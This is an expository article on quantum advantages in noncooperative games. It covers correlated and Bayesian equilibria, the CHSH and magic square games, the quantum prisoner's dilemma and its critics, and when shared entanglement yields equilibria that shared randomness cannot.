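# Quantum advantages in noncooperative games with several players: new equilibria and gains in social welfare

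## Games with private information, shared advice and entanglement

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people make choices and each person's result depends on what all of them choose. In a noncooperative game, each player pursues their own payoff and no contract binds them. A plan for the whole group is therefore stable only if nobody gains by abandoning it alone. Game theorists call a stable plan an equilibrium. A game's equilibria depend on the payoffs and on what the players can observe before they act. For example, a coin toss that everybody sees can create a new equilibrium. Entangled particles can create further ones, because their measurement results can match in ways that no prior agreement reproduces. In some games, the players earn more on average at these equilibria than ordinary randomness allows.

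The subject combines research in game theory and quantum physics that developed separately. In the 1960s John Harsanyi described games in which players hold private information, and in 1974 Robert Aumann showed how shared signals change the set of equilibria. In physics, John Bell had proved in 1964 that measurements on entangled particles can produce statistics that no shared list of instructions can explain. Wang, Scarpa and Winter (2026), in *Playing Bayesian games better with separable quantum states*, credit the breakthrough to La Mura and to Pappa, Kumar and colleagues, who showed in *Nonlocality and conflicting interest games* (2015) that shared entanglement can help even players with opposed interests.

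### Equilibria and a shared coin

In the Battle of the Sexes, a standard example from game theory, Alice and Bob want to spend Saturday night together, but Alice prefers the ballet and Bob the theatre. In the version that Pappa and colleagues use, an evening together at the ballet gives Alice 2 points and Bob 1, an evening together at the theatre gives Alice 1 and Bob 2, and an evening apart gives neither any points. Alice and Bob are the *players*, the two venues are their *actions*, and the points are their *payoffs*. A *pure strategy* specifies a single action, while a *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each action, and the player chooses at random according to those probabilities.

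A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of strategies, one per player, such that no player can raise their own expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. "Both to the ballet" is an equilibrium because Bob, though he would rather be at the theatre with Alice, would lose his one point by going there alone. "Both to the theatre" is an equilibrium for the same reason, with the roles swapped. In a third equilibrium, the players use mixed strategies: Alice picks the ballet with probability 2/3 and Bob picks it with probability 1/3. Alice then expects 2 × 1/3 from the ballet and 1 × 2/3 from the theatre, so she has no reason to prefer either, and neither does Bob. This equilibrium treats them alike, but they meet only 4/9 of the time and each expects only 2/3 of a point, less than either gets in the other two equilibria. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has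 at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

Suppose now that Alice and Bob both see the same fair coin before leaving home, and go to the ballet on heads and to the theatre on tails. On heads, Bob knows that Alice is going to the ballet, so disobeying the coin would give him 0 points instead of 1. Alice would also lose points by disobeying, and the same is true for both of them on tails. Each now expects 3/2 points. This is also the average of the two payoffs in either pure equilibrium, so the coin does not raise their total above what they could already reach. The benefit is fairness, because if both must expect the same payoff, the coin raises it from 2/3 to 3/2.

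Aumann's *correlated equilibrium* generalizes this trick. A device draws a list of signals $(s_1,\dots,s_n)$ from a commonly known distribution and shows each player only their own signal. Unlike the result of a public coin toss, the signals may differ from player to player. A rule for turning signals into actions is a correlated equilibrium if no player, after seeing their signal, expects to gain by deviating while the others follow the rule. *Advice* is the usual word for what the players receive, whether random bits or parts of a quantum state.

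### Private types and social welfare

In Harsanyi's games each player also knows something that the others do not, such as their own costs or aims. A *Bayesian game* has these ingredients:

- $n$ players, each with a set of possible *types* $t_i$ and a set of possible actions $a_i$;
- a *prior* $\Pi(t)$, the probability of each combination of types $t=(t_1,\dots,t_n)$, which everybody knows;
- a payoff function $u_i(t,a)$ for each player, which may depend on everyone's types and everyone's actions.

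The types are drawn at random, each player learns only their own, and all players choose their actions simultaneously. A pure strategy is now a function from types to actions. A player with two types and two actions has four of these functions: always 0, always 1, copy the type, or flip it. Treating each function as a single action turns the Bayesian game into an ordinary game, so Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium.

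As far as payoffs go, everything about the players' conduct fits into one table of probabilities $P(a|t)$, the chance of the joint actions $a$ when the types are $t$. This table is the players' *correlation*, and player $i$ expects

$$\langle u_i\rangle=\sum_t \Pi(t)\sum_a P(a|t)\,u_i(t,a).$$

Aumann's idea carries over directly. A device draws signals $s$ with probability $Q(s)$, without regard to the types, and player $i$ chooses the action $g_i(t_i,s_i)$. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2017), in *Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information*, reduce the test for a *classical correlated equilibrium* to one type, one signal and one alternative action at a time. For every player $i$ and every choice of $t_i$, $s_i$ and $a_i'$,

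$$\sum_{t_{-i},s_{-i}}\Pi(t)Q(s)\,u_i\big(t,g(t,s)\big)\;\ge\;\sum_{t_{-i},s_{-i}}\Pi(t)Q(s)\,u_i\big(t,a_i'\,g_{-i}(t_{-i},s_{-i})\big),$$

where the subscript $-i$ means "everyone except player $i$". The left side is what obedience earns, up to a constant factor, and the right side is what the player gets by playing $a_i'$ instead. The correlations that arise from such equilibria of a game $G$ form the set $\mathrm{Corr}(G)$.

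A game usually has many equilibria, and comparing them calls for a yardstick. *Social welfare* is the average of the players' expected payoffs:

$$SW(P)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\langle u_i\rangle .$$

Abbott, Mhalla and Pocreau (2022), in *Improving social welfare in non-cooperative games with different types of quantum resources*, and Wang and colleagues use this average, while Auletta and colleagues use the sum. The coin in the Battle of the Sexes therefore scores 3/2 as an average and 3 as a sum. Neither number shows how the players divide the total.

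In a *common-interest game* all players have the same payoff function, while in a *conflicting-interest game* they prefer different outcomes, as Alice and Bob do on Saturday night. Physicists studied common-interest games first, because Bell's theorem translates into them directly.

### Qubits, measurements and the Born rule

A *qubit* is the smallest quantum system, for instance the polarisation of a single photon. If its *state* is fully known, a unit vector describes it:

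$$|\psi\rangle=\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle,\qquad |\alpha|^2+|\beta|^2=1,$$

where $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ are two perpendicular reference vectors and $\alpha,\beta$ are complex numbers. A measurement in this reference basis gives 0 with probability $|\alpha|^2$ and 1 with probability $|\beta|^2$.

Sources often emit different states at random, and a *density matrix* covers that case too. It is a matrix $\rho$ with no negative eigenvalues and trace 1 (the trace, written Tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries). A known vector $|\psi\rangle$ has the density matrix $\rho=|\psi\rangle\langle\psi|$, which projects onto it. A source that emits $|\psi_k\rangle$ with probability $p_k$ has $\rho=\sum_k p_k|\psi_k\rangle\langle\psi_k|$.

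The most general measurement goes by the name POVM, for positive operator-valued measure. It assigns to every outcome $s$ a matrix $M_s$ with no negative eigenvalues, and these matrices add up to the identity matrix $\mathbb 1$. The *Born rule* then supplies the probabilities:

$$\Pr(s)=\mathrm{Tr}(\rho M_s).$$

The conditions on $\rho$ and $M_s$ guarantee that these numbers are nonnegative and sum to 1. Ordinary probability theory is the special case in which every matrix is diagonal, and the diagonal of $\rho$ is then a probability distribution.

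A measurement with two outcomes fits into a single matrix, an *observable* $A=M_0-M_1$. The convention is that $+1$ stands for the answer 0 and $-1$ for the answer 1, and $\mathrm{Tr}(\rho A)$ is then the probability of answering 0 minus the probability of answering 1. The two observables that do most of the work in these games are the Pauli matrices

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

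Measuring $Z$ distinguishes $|0\rangle$ from $|1\rangle$, and measuring $X$ distinguishes $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$ from $(|0\rangle-|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$. If a qubit is in the state $|0\rangle$, measuring $Z$ always gives $+1$, while measuring $X$ gives $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.

When several players hold one system each, the joint state lives on the tensor product of their spaces (symbol $\otimes$), which for two qubits has the reference vectors $|00\rangle,|01\rangle,|10\rangle,|11\rangle$. Measurements combine in the same way: the probability of joint outcomes $a_1,\dots,a_n$ is $\mathrm{Tr}\,\rho(M_{a_1}\otimes\cdots\otimes M_{a_n})$. A joint state is *separable* if it has the form

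$$\rho=\sum_k p_k\,\rho_1^{k}\otimes\cdots\otimes\rho_n^{k}.$$

People in different places can prepare such a state by sharing the random number $k$ and each making their own part. Any state that cannot be written in this form is *entangled*.

The standard entangled state of two qubits is $|\phi^+\rangle=(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt2$. If both holders measure $Z$, their results always agree. The same is true of a source that sends $|00\rangle$ half the time and $|11\rangle$ half the time. But if both measure $X$, the results still always agree with $|\phi^+\rangle$, while with the random source they are independent coin flips. A game with types is a natural way to exploit this agreement across incompatible measurements, because a player can let the type select the measurement.

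### The CHSH game

The simplest game of this kind takes its name from John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published the inequality behind it in 1969. Alice and Bob receive types $t_1$ and $t_2$, which are independent fair bits, and answer with bits $a_1$ and $a_2$. They win if

$$a_1\oplus a_2=t_1t_2,$$

where $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2. So they must agree, unless both types are 1, in which case they must differ. Each earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

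Take players without any quantum resource first, and suppose that each follows a fixed function. To win on all four combinations of types they would need

$$a_1(0)\oplus a_2(0)=0,\quad a_1(0)\oplus a_2(1)=0,\quad a_1(1)\oplus a_2(0)=0,\quad a_1(1)\oplus a_2(1)=1.$$

When the four equations are added, the left sides total 0 modulo 2, because every answer occurs twice, while the right sides total 1. At least one equation must therefore fail, so the players win at most 3/4 of rounds. They reach this limit by always answering 0. Shared randomness does not help, because it only selects one pair of fixed functions in each round, and an average of win rates cannot exceed the largest of them. In *Quantum Pseudo-Telepathy*, Brassard, Broadbent and Tapp prove this last step for every game of the same form.

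Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, write out the entangled strategy. The players share $|\phi^+\rangle$. For an angle $\theta$, define

$$|\phi_0(\theta)\rangle=\cos\theta|0\rangle+\sin\theta|1\rangle,\qquad|\phi_1(\theta)\rangle=-\sin\theta|0\rangle+\cos\theta|1\rangle.$$

A player who "measures at angle $\theta$" finds out which of these two vectors describes the qubit and answers with its index. Alice uses the angle 0 for type 0 and $\pi/4$ for type 1, which amounts to measuring $Z$ or $X$. Bob uses $\pi/8$ for type 0 and $-\pi/8$ for type 1, which amounts to measuring $(Z+X)/\sqrt2$ or $(Z-X)/\sqrt2$. If Alice measures at $\alpha$ and Bob at $\beta$, the Born rule gives each of the two agreeing outcomes the probability $\tfrac12\cos^2(\alpha-\beta)$, so the players agree with probability $\cos^2(\alpha-\beta)$. Whenever at least one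 type is 0 their angles lie $\pi/8$ apart, and they agree, as they should, with probability $\cos^2(\pi/8)$. When both types are 1 the angles lie $3\pi/8$ apart, and they differ, again as they should, with probability $\sin^2(3\pi/8)=\cos^2(\pi/8)$. The strategy therefore wins with probability

$$\cos^2(\pi/8)=\frac{2+\sqrt2}{4}\approx0.854$$

on every combination of types.

Boris Tsirelson proved that no entangled strategy does better, and the argument also exposes the source of the gain. Let $E(t_1,t_2)$ be the probability that the players agree minus the probability that they differ, and let

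$$S=E(0,0)+E(0,1)+E(1,0)-E(1,1).$$

The winning probability equals $\tfrac12+S/8$, a conversion that *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) uses to pass between the game and the physicists' inequality. The classical limit of 3/4 is the same statement as $S\le2$. For quantum players, write $A_0,A_1$ for Alice's two observables and $B_0,B_1$ for Bob's. Then $S$ is the expected value of the operator $\mathcal S=A_0\otimes B_0+A_0\otimes B_1+A_1\otimes B_0-A_1\otimes B_1$. Each observable squares to the identity (on a large enough system one can always arrange this), and multiplying out gives

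$$\mathcal S^2=4\cdot\mathbb 1-(A_0A_1-A_1A_0)\otimes(B_0B_1-B_1B_0).$$

Each commutator has norm at most 2, so $\mathcal S^2$ is at most 8 and $S$ is at most $2\sqrt2$, which corresponds to a winning probability of 0.854. If Alice's observables commute, or Bob's do, the product of commutators is zero and the bound drops to the classical value of 2, so entanglement gives no advantage in this game.

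Since Alice and Bob have the same payoff, a strategy that maximizes it is also stable. Any deviation that helped Alice would help Bob equally, which is impossible because their payoff is already at its maximum. This argument holds for every common-interest game but does not apply when the players' payoffs differ.

Laboratories can test the predicted gap between 0.75 and 0.854. According to *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025), the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Alain Aspect, John Clauser and Anton Zeilinger for observing entanglement through experiments of this type. The gap narrows somewhat but remains if the players receive the questions of many copies of the game at once and must win them all. Classical players can then coordinate across copies and do better than 3/4 per copy. Ambainis (2026), in *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game*,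 proved that their best rate per copy approaches $(1+\sqrt5)/4\approx0.809$ as the number of copies grows, compared with 0.854 with entanglement.

### Why entanglement carries no message

It is tempting to think that Alice's particle informs Bob's of her type. The Born rule excludes this. Suppose that Alice applies the measurement $M^{t_1}$ and Bob the measurement $N^{t_2}$. To find the probability of Alice's answer alone, add up over everything that Bob might see. His matrices sum to the identity, so

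$$\sum_{a_2}\mathrm{Tr}\,\rho\big(M^{t_1}_{a_1}\otimes N^{t_2}_{a_2}\big)=\mathrm{Tr}\,\rho\big(M^{t_1}_{a_1}\otimes\mathbb 1\big),$$

and Bob's type has dropped out. In the CHSH strategy Alice sees a fair coin flip whichever type she has and whatever Bob does. The pattern becomes visible only to somebody who compares the two answers.

Some tasks are therefore impossible even with entanglement. Brassard and colleagues describe a game in which two separated players each hear the name of an animal and must both say whether the names were the same. If Bob always hears "lion", a perfect strategy would tell him whether Alice also heard "lion", and so would transmit information from her to him. The CHSH game avoids this problem because winning constrains only $a_1\oplus a_2$, so each answer on its own can be random.

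The rule against messages does not by itself explain why quantum players stop at 0.854. Consider a box with one terminal for Alice and one for Bob, which takes in their types and returns answers with

$$P(a_1,a_2|t_1,t_2)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12&\text{if }a_1\oplus a_2=t_1t_2,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each answer on its own is a fair coin flip, so the box transmits nothing, but it wins every round. It is usually called the PR box, after Sandu Popescu and Daniel Rohrlich, who gave it a physical meaning in 1994. *Feats, Features and Failures of the PR-box* traces the table to earlier mathematical work by Tsirelson. No quantum state produces this table, but a trusted mediator could by collecting both types and handing back suitable answers.

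Auletta and colleagues contrast this box with a cruder mediator, who always tells Alice to answer 0 and tells Bob to answer 1 if both types are 1 and 0 otherwise. Those instructions also win every round, but when Bob is told 1 he learns that Alice's type is 1, whereas the box's randomness keeps her type hidden. *Test to separate quantum theory from non-signaling theories* (2017) shows that some randomness of this sort is unavoidable, because if Alice always gives the same answer to type 0, even message-free boxes win no more than 3/4 of rounds.

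### Local, quantum and no-signalling correlations

The three limits of the CHSH game belong to three classes of correlation, and the definitions work for any number of players. A correlation is *local* if shared randomness $\lambda$, drawn with probability $\mu(\lambda)$ independently of the types, can produce it:

$$P(a|t)=\sum_\lambda\mu(\lambda)\prod_{i}P_i(a_i|t_i,\lambda).$$

Brunner, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2013), in *Bell nonlocality*, explain the formula with two PhD students who have unlimited computing power and a common stock of random data, but who cannot talk once they have heard their questions. Local correlations are exactly those that the students can simulate. A correlation is *quantum* if some joint state and some local measurements produce it:

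$$P(a|t)=\mathrm{Tr}\,\rho\big(M^{t_1}_{a_1}\otimes\cdots\otimes M^{t_n}_{a_n}\big).$$

And it is *no-signalling* (game theorists say *belief-invariant*) if no group of players can learn anything from its answers about the types of the rest. For every group $I$, with $J$ the remaining players,

$$\sum_{a_J}P(a_I,a_J|t_I,t_J)=\sum_{a_J}P(a_I,a_J|t_I,t_J')\qquad\text{for all }a_I,t_I,t_J,t_J'.$$

Every local correlation is quantum. If the players share the separable state $\sum_\lambda\mu(\lambda)|\lambda\rangle\langle\lambda|\otimes\cdots\otimes|\lambda\rangle\langle\lambda|$, which gives each of them a quantum record of $\lambda$, and player $i$ uses the diagonal measurement $M^{t_i}_{a_i}=\sum_\lambda P_i(a_i|t_i,\lambda)|\lambda\rangle\langle\lambda|$, then the Born rule gives the local formula. Every quantum correlation is no-signalling, by the calculation that removed Bob's type above,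 with the group $J$ in place of Bob. The CHSH game shows that both inclusions are strict.

| Class of correlation | What can produce it | Best chance of winning CHSH | Largest $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | shared randomness | $3/4$ | $2$ |
| Quantum | a shared quantum state and local measurements | $(2+\sqrt2)/4\approx0.854$ | $2\sqrt2$ |
| No-signalling | in general, a mediator who hears the types | $1$ | $4$ |

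The classes also differ in shape, which affects how hard it is to optimise over them. Brunner and colleagues describe the local set as a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners are the fixed strategies. The CHSH game has 16 of them, since Alice and Bob each have four possible functions. A Bell inequality such as $S\le2$ is a linear bound that the whole polytope obeys. The no-signalling set is also a polytope, while the quantum set is convex but has no finite list of corners. The classes can differ only if each player has at least two possible inputs, because with a single input each, any table can be reproduced by a local model.

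### Pseudo-telepathy

Entangled players still lose about 15% of rounds in the CHSH game. A *pseudo-telepathy game* is a common-interest game in which players who share entanglement are certain to win on every permitted question, while players who share only randomness cannot guarantee this. To a classical observer, the entangled players would seem to read each other's minds, although no information passes between them.

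The magic square game is the best-known example for two players. A referee asks Alice to fill in one row or column of a 3 × 3 grid with bits, and asks Bob for the bit in a single cell of that row or column. To win, Alice's bits must have an even sum in a row or an odd sum in a column, and Bob's bit must match hers for that cell. Fixed answers could always win only if Bob's nine bits formed a grid that obeyed every parity rule. No such grid exists, because the sum of all nine bits would be even when added by rows and odd when added by columns. Fixed answers therefore fail on at least one of the 18 possible question pairs, and the maximum classical winning probability is 17/18, as Cleve and colleagues report. Players who share two entangled pairs of qubits can win every time. Their strategy replaces the nine bits with nine observables whose products along rows and columns obey the parity rules.

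Winning a pseudo-telepathy game with certainty takes more than one entangled pair of qubits. According to *Pseudo-telepathy*, the minimum is a pair of entangled three-level systems or three entangled qubits. Even with a certain win, the quantum advantage can be small. In the magic square game, the quantum winning probability exceeds the classical maximum by 1/18, or about 0.056, roughly half the gap in the CHSH game. Brassard and colleagues stress that a single win proves nothing, because classical players may have been lucky. Evidence requires a long run of rounds in which the players win more often than the classical maximum permits.

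If a pseudo-telepathy game gives every player the same payoff for a win and nothing for a loss, a quantum strategy that always wins is an equilibrium, because no deviation can give anyone more than a certain win. If the payoff for winning depends on the answers given, that strategy is no longer guaranteed to be an equilibrium, because a player may accept some losses to give the answer with the higher payoff more often.

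## Setting up the game so that a quantum gain means something

Physicists have brought quantum mechanics into games in two ways. One gives the players new moves, letting them act on a quantum object that a referee then measures to determine the payoffs. The other keeps the actions and payoffs the same and changes only what the players share before they choose. Much of the early work used the first approach and reported large gains, including a way out of the prisoner's dilemma. Those gains depend heavily on which moves the rules allow, and critics have argued that they are gains in a different game from the original.

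### Giving the players quantum moves

*Quantum strategies* (Meyer, 1999) describes a coin game between Captain Picard and another *Star Trek* character. Picard puts a penny heads up in a box. His opponent, then Picard, then the opponent again either flips the penny or leaves it, without looking. The opponent wins if the penny ends heads up. With ordinary moves, both players do best to randomise, and each wins half the time. In the quantum version, the penny is a qubit, with $|0\rangle$ for heads and $|1\rangle$ for tails, and only the opponent can use quantum operations. The opponent's first move turns $|0\rangle$ into $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$. A flip swaps $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$, which leaves this state unchanged, so Picard's choice has no effect. The opponent's second move reverses the first, so the penny is certain to end heads up.

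Picard loses because he has fewer moves to choose from. If he can use quantum operations too, no pair of definite plans is stable, since any player who is not certain to win can switch to an operation that guarantees a win. Meyer proves that an equilibrium exists again once both players can choose among quantum operations at random.

In *Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies* (1999), Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein let both players in the prisoner's dilemma choose from the same quantum moves. In the ordinary game, Alice and Bob each cooperate (C) or defect (D). Both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

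The quantum version uses two qubits with reference vectors $|C\rangle$ and $|D\rangle$. The referee starts with $|CC\rangle$ and applies an entangling operation $J$. At full strength this is

$$J=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(\mathbb 1+i\,\hat D\otimes\hat D\big),\qquad J|CC\rangle=\frac{|CC\rangle+i|DD\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

Each player receives one qubit, applies an operation to it and sends it back. The referee then applies the inverse operation $J^\dagger$, measures each qubit as C or D, and pays the players according to the ordinary payoff table.

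The players' operations are *unitary* matrices, which describe the reversible changes of a quantum state. Eisert and colleagues allow the family

$$U(\theta,\phi):\quad|C\rangle\mapsto e^{i\phi}\cos(\theta/2)\,|C\rangle-\sin(\theta/2)\,|D\rangle,\qquad|D\rangle\mapsto\sin(\theta/2)\,|C\rangle+e^{-i\phi}\cos(\theta/2)\,|D\rangle,$$

with $\theta$ between 0 and $\pi$ and $\phi$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. Cooperation is $\hat C=U(0,0)$, which does nothing, and defection is $\hat D=U(\pi,0)$, which exchanges the two reference vectors up to a sign. If both players keep $\phi=0$, the scheme reproduces the classical game, including its mixed strategies. The new possibilities come from $\phi$, and above all from the move

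$$\hat Q=U(0,\pi/2)=\begin{pmatrix}i&0\\0&-i\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose that Alice plays $\hat Q$ and Bob plays $\hat C$. The shared state becomes $(i|CC\rangle+|DD\rangle)/\sqrt2$, which is exactly $J|DD\rangle$. The referee's inverse operation turns it into $|DD\rangle$, and both earn 1. If both play $\hat Q$, the state returns to $J|CC\rangle$, apart from an overall minus sign that has no effect, and both earn 3. The same calculation for the other pairs gives these payoffs, with Alice's first:

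| Alice \ Bob | $\hat C$ | $\hat D$ | $\hat Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat C$ | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| $\hat D$ | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| $\hat Q$ | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Mutual defection is no longer stable, because Alice can answer $\hat D$ with $\hat Q$ and earn 5. Against $\hat Q$, on the other hand, her payoff from any move in the family is

$$\cos^2(\theta/2)\,(3\sin^2\phi+\cos^2\phi)\le 3,$$

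and she reaches 3 by playing $\hat Q$ herself. So $(\hat Q,\hat Q)$ is an equilibrium that pays as much as mutual cooperation. If the referee leaves out the entanglement, the players are back at mutual defection. Eisert and colleagues concluded that quantum strategies let the players escape the dilemma.

### Allowing every move

The family $U(\theta,\phi)$ leaves out many operations that a player with a qubit could perform. One is $\hat D$ followed by $\hat Q$, which equals $iX$, where $X$ is the Pauli matrix. If Bob plays $\hat Q$ and Alice answers with $iX$, the shared state becomes $-J|DC\rangle$. The referee then finds that Alice defected and Bob cooperated, so she earns 5 and he earns 0. Allowing this operation therefore removes the cooperative equilibrium.

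Benjamin and Hayden made this point in their *Comment on "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies"*. They also showed that no other pair of unitary moves could replace it as an equilibrium. When the two qubits are maximally entangled, anything Alice does to hers has the same effect as some operation on Bob's. Bob can therefore cancel her move and add whatever produces his favourite outcome, and Alice can do the same to him. *Nash Equilibria in Quantum Games* (Landsburg, 2011) generalises the result to games with two players and two actions each. In these games, definite quantum moves can form an equilibrium only if one cell of the payoff table is best for both players. The prisoner's dilemma has no such cell, because Alice's best outcome is Bob's worst.

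An equilibrium does exist if the players may randomise. When Alice picks her operation uniformly from all unitary ones, all four outcomes are equally likely whatever Bob does, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Each player then expects the average of the four payoffs in the table, $(3+0+5+1)/4=2.25$. Eisert and colleagues had reported this equilibrium in a note on players who may use any local operation, and pointed out that 2.25 is still better than the classical 1. Benjamin and Hayden showed that this comparison depends on the payoffs, by changing them while keeping the structure of the dilemma. With 5 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection, 6 for a lone defector and 0 for the victim, the random equilibrium gives each player 3.75, less than classical defection. With payoffs of 3, 1, 9 and 0, in the same order, it gives 3.25, more than mutual cooperation. Landsburg found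 the same averaging in zero-sum games of this size, where every quantum equilibrium in mixed strategies gives each player the mean of their four possible payoffs.

*Nash Equilibrium in the Quantum Battle of Sexes Game* justifies restricting the players to the smaller set of moves on the grounds that there is virtually no equilibrium when all unitary moves are allowed. That explains why a theorist might want the restriction, but not why a player would obey it. Benjamin and Hayden doubted that the restriction could represent any physical limit, such as poor equipment, because a player who can perform both $\hat D$ and $\hat Q$ can presumably perform one after the other, which the restriction forbids. *On Nash equilibria in Eisert-Lewenstein-Wilkens game* (2015) also finds the restricted set hard to justify.

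### Games with more than two players

The cancelling trick works in two-player games because each player's opponent controls the whole other half of the entangled state. With three or more players, no single opponent controls all the other qubits. *Multi-Player Quantum Games* (Benjamin and Hayden, 2001) reports equilibria in such games that hold even when players may do anything quantum mechanics permits to their own qubits, including measuring them or adding further particles.

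The first example is the minority game. Each player picks 0 or 1, and a player in the minority earns a point. Nobody scores if the split is even or the choice is unanimous. Four players who choose at random each expect 1/8 of a point. In the quantum version each can expect 1/4, the most four equal players can get, because at most one can win in any round. At the proposed equilibrium, the other three players' answers take all eight possible values with equal probability, and nothing the fourth player does locally can change that. In six of the eight cases the other three already disagree, so the fourth cannot be in the minority. The fourth player therefore wins at most 2/8 of the time, which the equilibrium already provides, so no player gains by deviating alone.

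In another example, a three-player dilemma, each player has an action that is best whatever the others do, and the classical outcome gives everybody a payoff of 2. The quantum version has an equilibrium with payoffs of 5, 9 and 5.

Quantum moves do not always help, however. In the three-player minority game, definite unitary moves add nothing to the classical strategies. Benjamin and Hayden also constructed a game whose excellent classical outcome stops being stable when the players receive quantum moves, and every quantum equilibrium is worse. Whether quantum moves help depends on the number of players, the payoff table and the entanglement that the referee supplies. In the four-player minority game, players can also reach the maximum without any quantum resource if they all receive a copy of the same two random bits, which they can use to decide who will be in the minority.

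### The objection that it is a different game

van Enk and Pike, in *Classical Rules in Quantum Games* (2002), asked whether the quantum solution solves the original game and whether it is really quantum. Their model of success was Peter Shor's factoring algorithm, which uses quantum operations but solves the same problem that classical computers face. The quantum prisoner's dilemma, they argued, fails both tests. Anyone can read the three-by-three table above as an ordinary game in which each player has a third option, and nothing in that table mentions qubits. Its solution is $(\hat Q,\hat Q)$, but two prisoners who can only confess or stay silent do not have that option. A game consists of its rules, so new rules make a new game. Van Enk and Pike also found it odd that an interrogator should help the prisoners by handing them an entangled state.

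Eisert and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They granted that the players could telephone their chosen angles to a judge, who would compute the probabilities and toss a biased four-sided coin. But this would require sending four real numbers, while the quantum scheme needs only two qubits, so they concluded that only quantum mechanics could implement the game when resources are limited. Van Enk and Pike replied that efficiency plays no role in a prisoner's dilemma. Eisert and colleagues also pointed out that their probabilities violate Bell-type inequalities. Van Enk and Pike denied that nonlocal correlations contribute to the result, because the qubits return to one place for the final joint operation.

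Another defence is that the quantum game contains the classical one, which reappears whenever both players keep $\phi=0$. This makes the scheme a legitimate generalisation, but an equilibrium of the larger game may have no bearing on the smaller one. *Nonclassical rules in quantum games* (2020) cites both a 2017 paper by Vyas and Benjamin that set out to refute van Enk and Pike and a reply by Berry Groisman, *When quantum games can be played classically* (2018). Groisman agrees with van Enk and Pike that the scheme is an extended game, which a larger classical payoff table can represent. The critics have the better case on the narrow question of whether quantum players escape the prisoner's dilemma, because the escape depends on the referee giving the players another option and processing their answers jointly before assigning payoffs.

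A different deflationary point applies to the second way of bringing quantum mechanics into games, in which players use quantum devices only to decide what to do. Dahl and Landsburg (2011), in *Quantum Strategies*, credit the economist David Levine with observing that, if no player has private information, the resulting equilibria are always correlated equilibria in Aumann's sense.

### Keeping the rules and sharing a quantum state

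Zhang (2010), in *Quantum Strategic Game Theory*, removes the features that caused the trouble. Players may apply any physically possible operation to their own part of a shared state. They then measure it in the reference basis, whose vectors stand for the actions of the classical game, and receive the classical payoffs. Zhang omits a final operation by a referee because the classical model has none. For example, when a traffic light tells one driver to stop and another to go, the drivers act and face the consequences, and nobody processes their decisions further.

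In this setting, suppose that the game has complete information, meaning that nobody has a private type. Let the shared state $\rho$ be a quantum equilibrium, and let $p(s)=\langle s|\rho|s\rangle$ be the probability that the players measure the joint action $s$. Zhang proves that $p$ is a classical correlated equilibrium. If it were not, some player $i$ who received the recommendation $s_i$ would gain by playing $s_i'$ instead:

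$$\sum_{r}p(s_i,r)\,\big[u_i(s_i',r)-u_i(s_i,r)\big]>0,$$

where $r$ runs over the joint actions of the other players. The player holding the quantum state could then measure it, keep every result other than $s_i$, and replace $s_i$ by $s_i'$. This is a permitted quantum operation, and it would raise the player's payoff by exactly the sum above. So $\rho$ would not have been an equilibrium in the first place.

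Defection is always the better action in the prisoner's dilemma with unchanged rules, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium and, by the theorem, no shared state can improve on it. The theorem also explains the difference between Benjamin and Hayden's two examples. In the four-player minority game, the referee's final operation only mixes each list of answers with its opposite, which has the same minority, so the payoffs are the same without it. The game already fits Zhang's model, and shared random bits do as well as entanglement, as the theorem implies. In the three-player dilemma, each player has a dominant action, so no correlated equilibrium can give a payoff above 2. The payoffs of 5, 9 and 5 must come from the referee's joint operation.

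In Zhang's setting, a single entangled pair is enough to generate some correlated equilibria described by $n$ bits, while players without it need at least $\log_2 n$ shared random bits. Classical players could still reach the same payoffs.

Holding a quantum state can even make cooperation harder. *Quantum Correlated Equilibria in Classical Complete Information Games* (Deckelbaum, 2011) studies players who share a pure state, which is described by a single vector. It excludes random mixtures of states because somebody trustworthy would have to prepare them. Every resulting equilibrium is also a classical correlated equilibrium, but some classical correlated equilibria cannot be achieved this way. In Deckelbaum's example, two players each earn 6 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. A mediator who recommends (0,1), (1,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/3 each creates a correlated equilibrium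 worth 4 to each player. The natural quantum substitute is the state $(|01\rangle+|10\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt3$. But if the first player rotates their qubit before measuring, so that $|0\rangle$ becomes $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$ and $|1\rangle$ becomes $(|0\rangle-|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$, the actions differ with probability 5/6 instead of 2/3, and the payoff rises to 5. Deckelbaum proves that no other pure state achieves the mediator's distribution in equilibrium. Zhang's model avoids this problem because it also allows the mixture $\sum_s p(s)|s\rangle\langle s|$, which is ordinary shared randomness in quantum notation, so players cannot gain by rotating their qubits.

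### Why private types make the difference

The complete-information theorem holds because each player has only one measurement to make. A mediator could carry out all the measurements in advance and send each player their result, and the players would be no worse off. With private types, the mediator would have to send each player a result for every type they might have. If the types require incompatible measurements, such a list of results may not exist.

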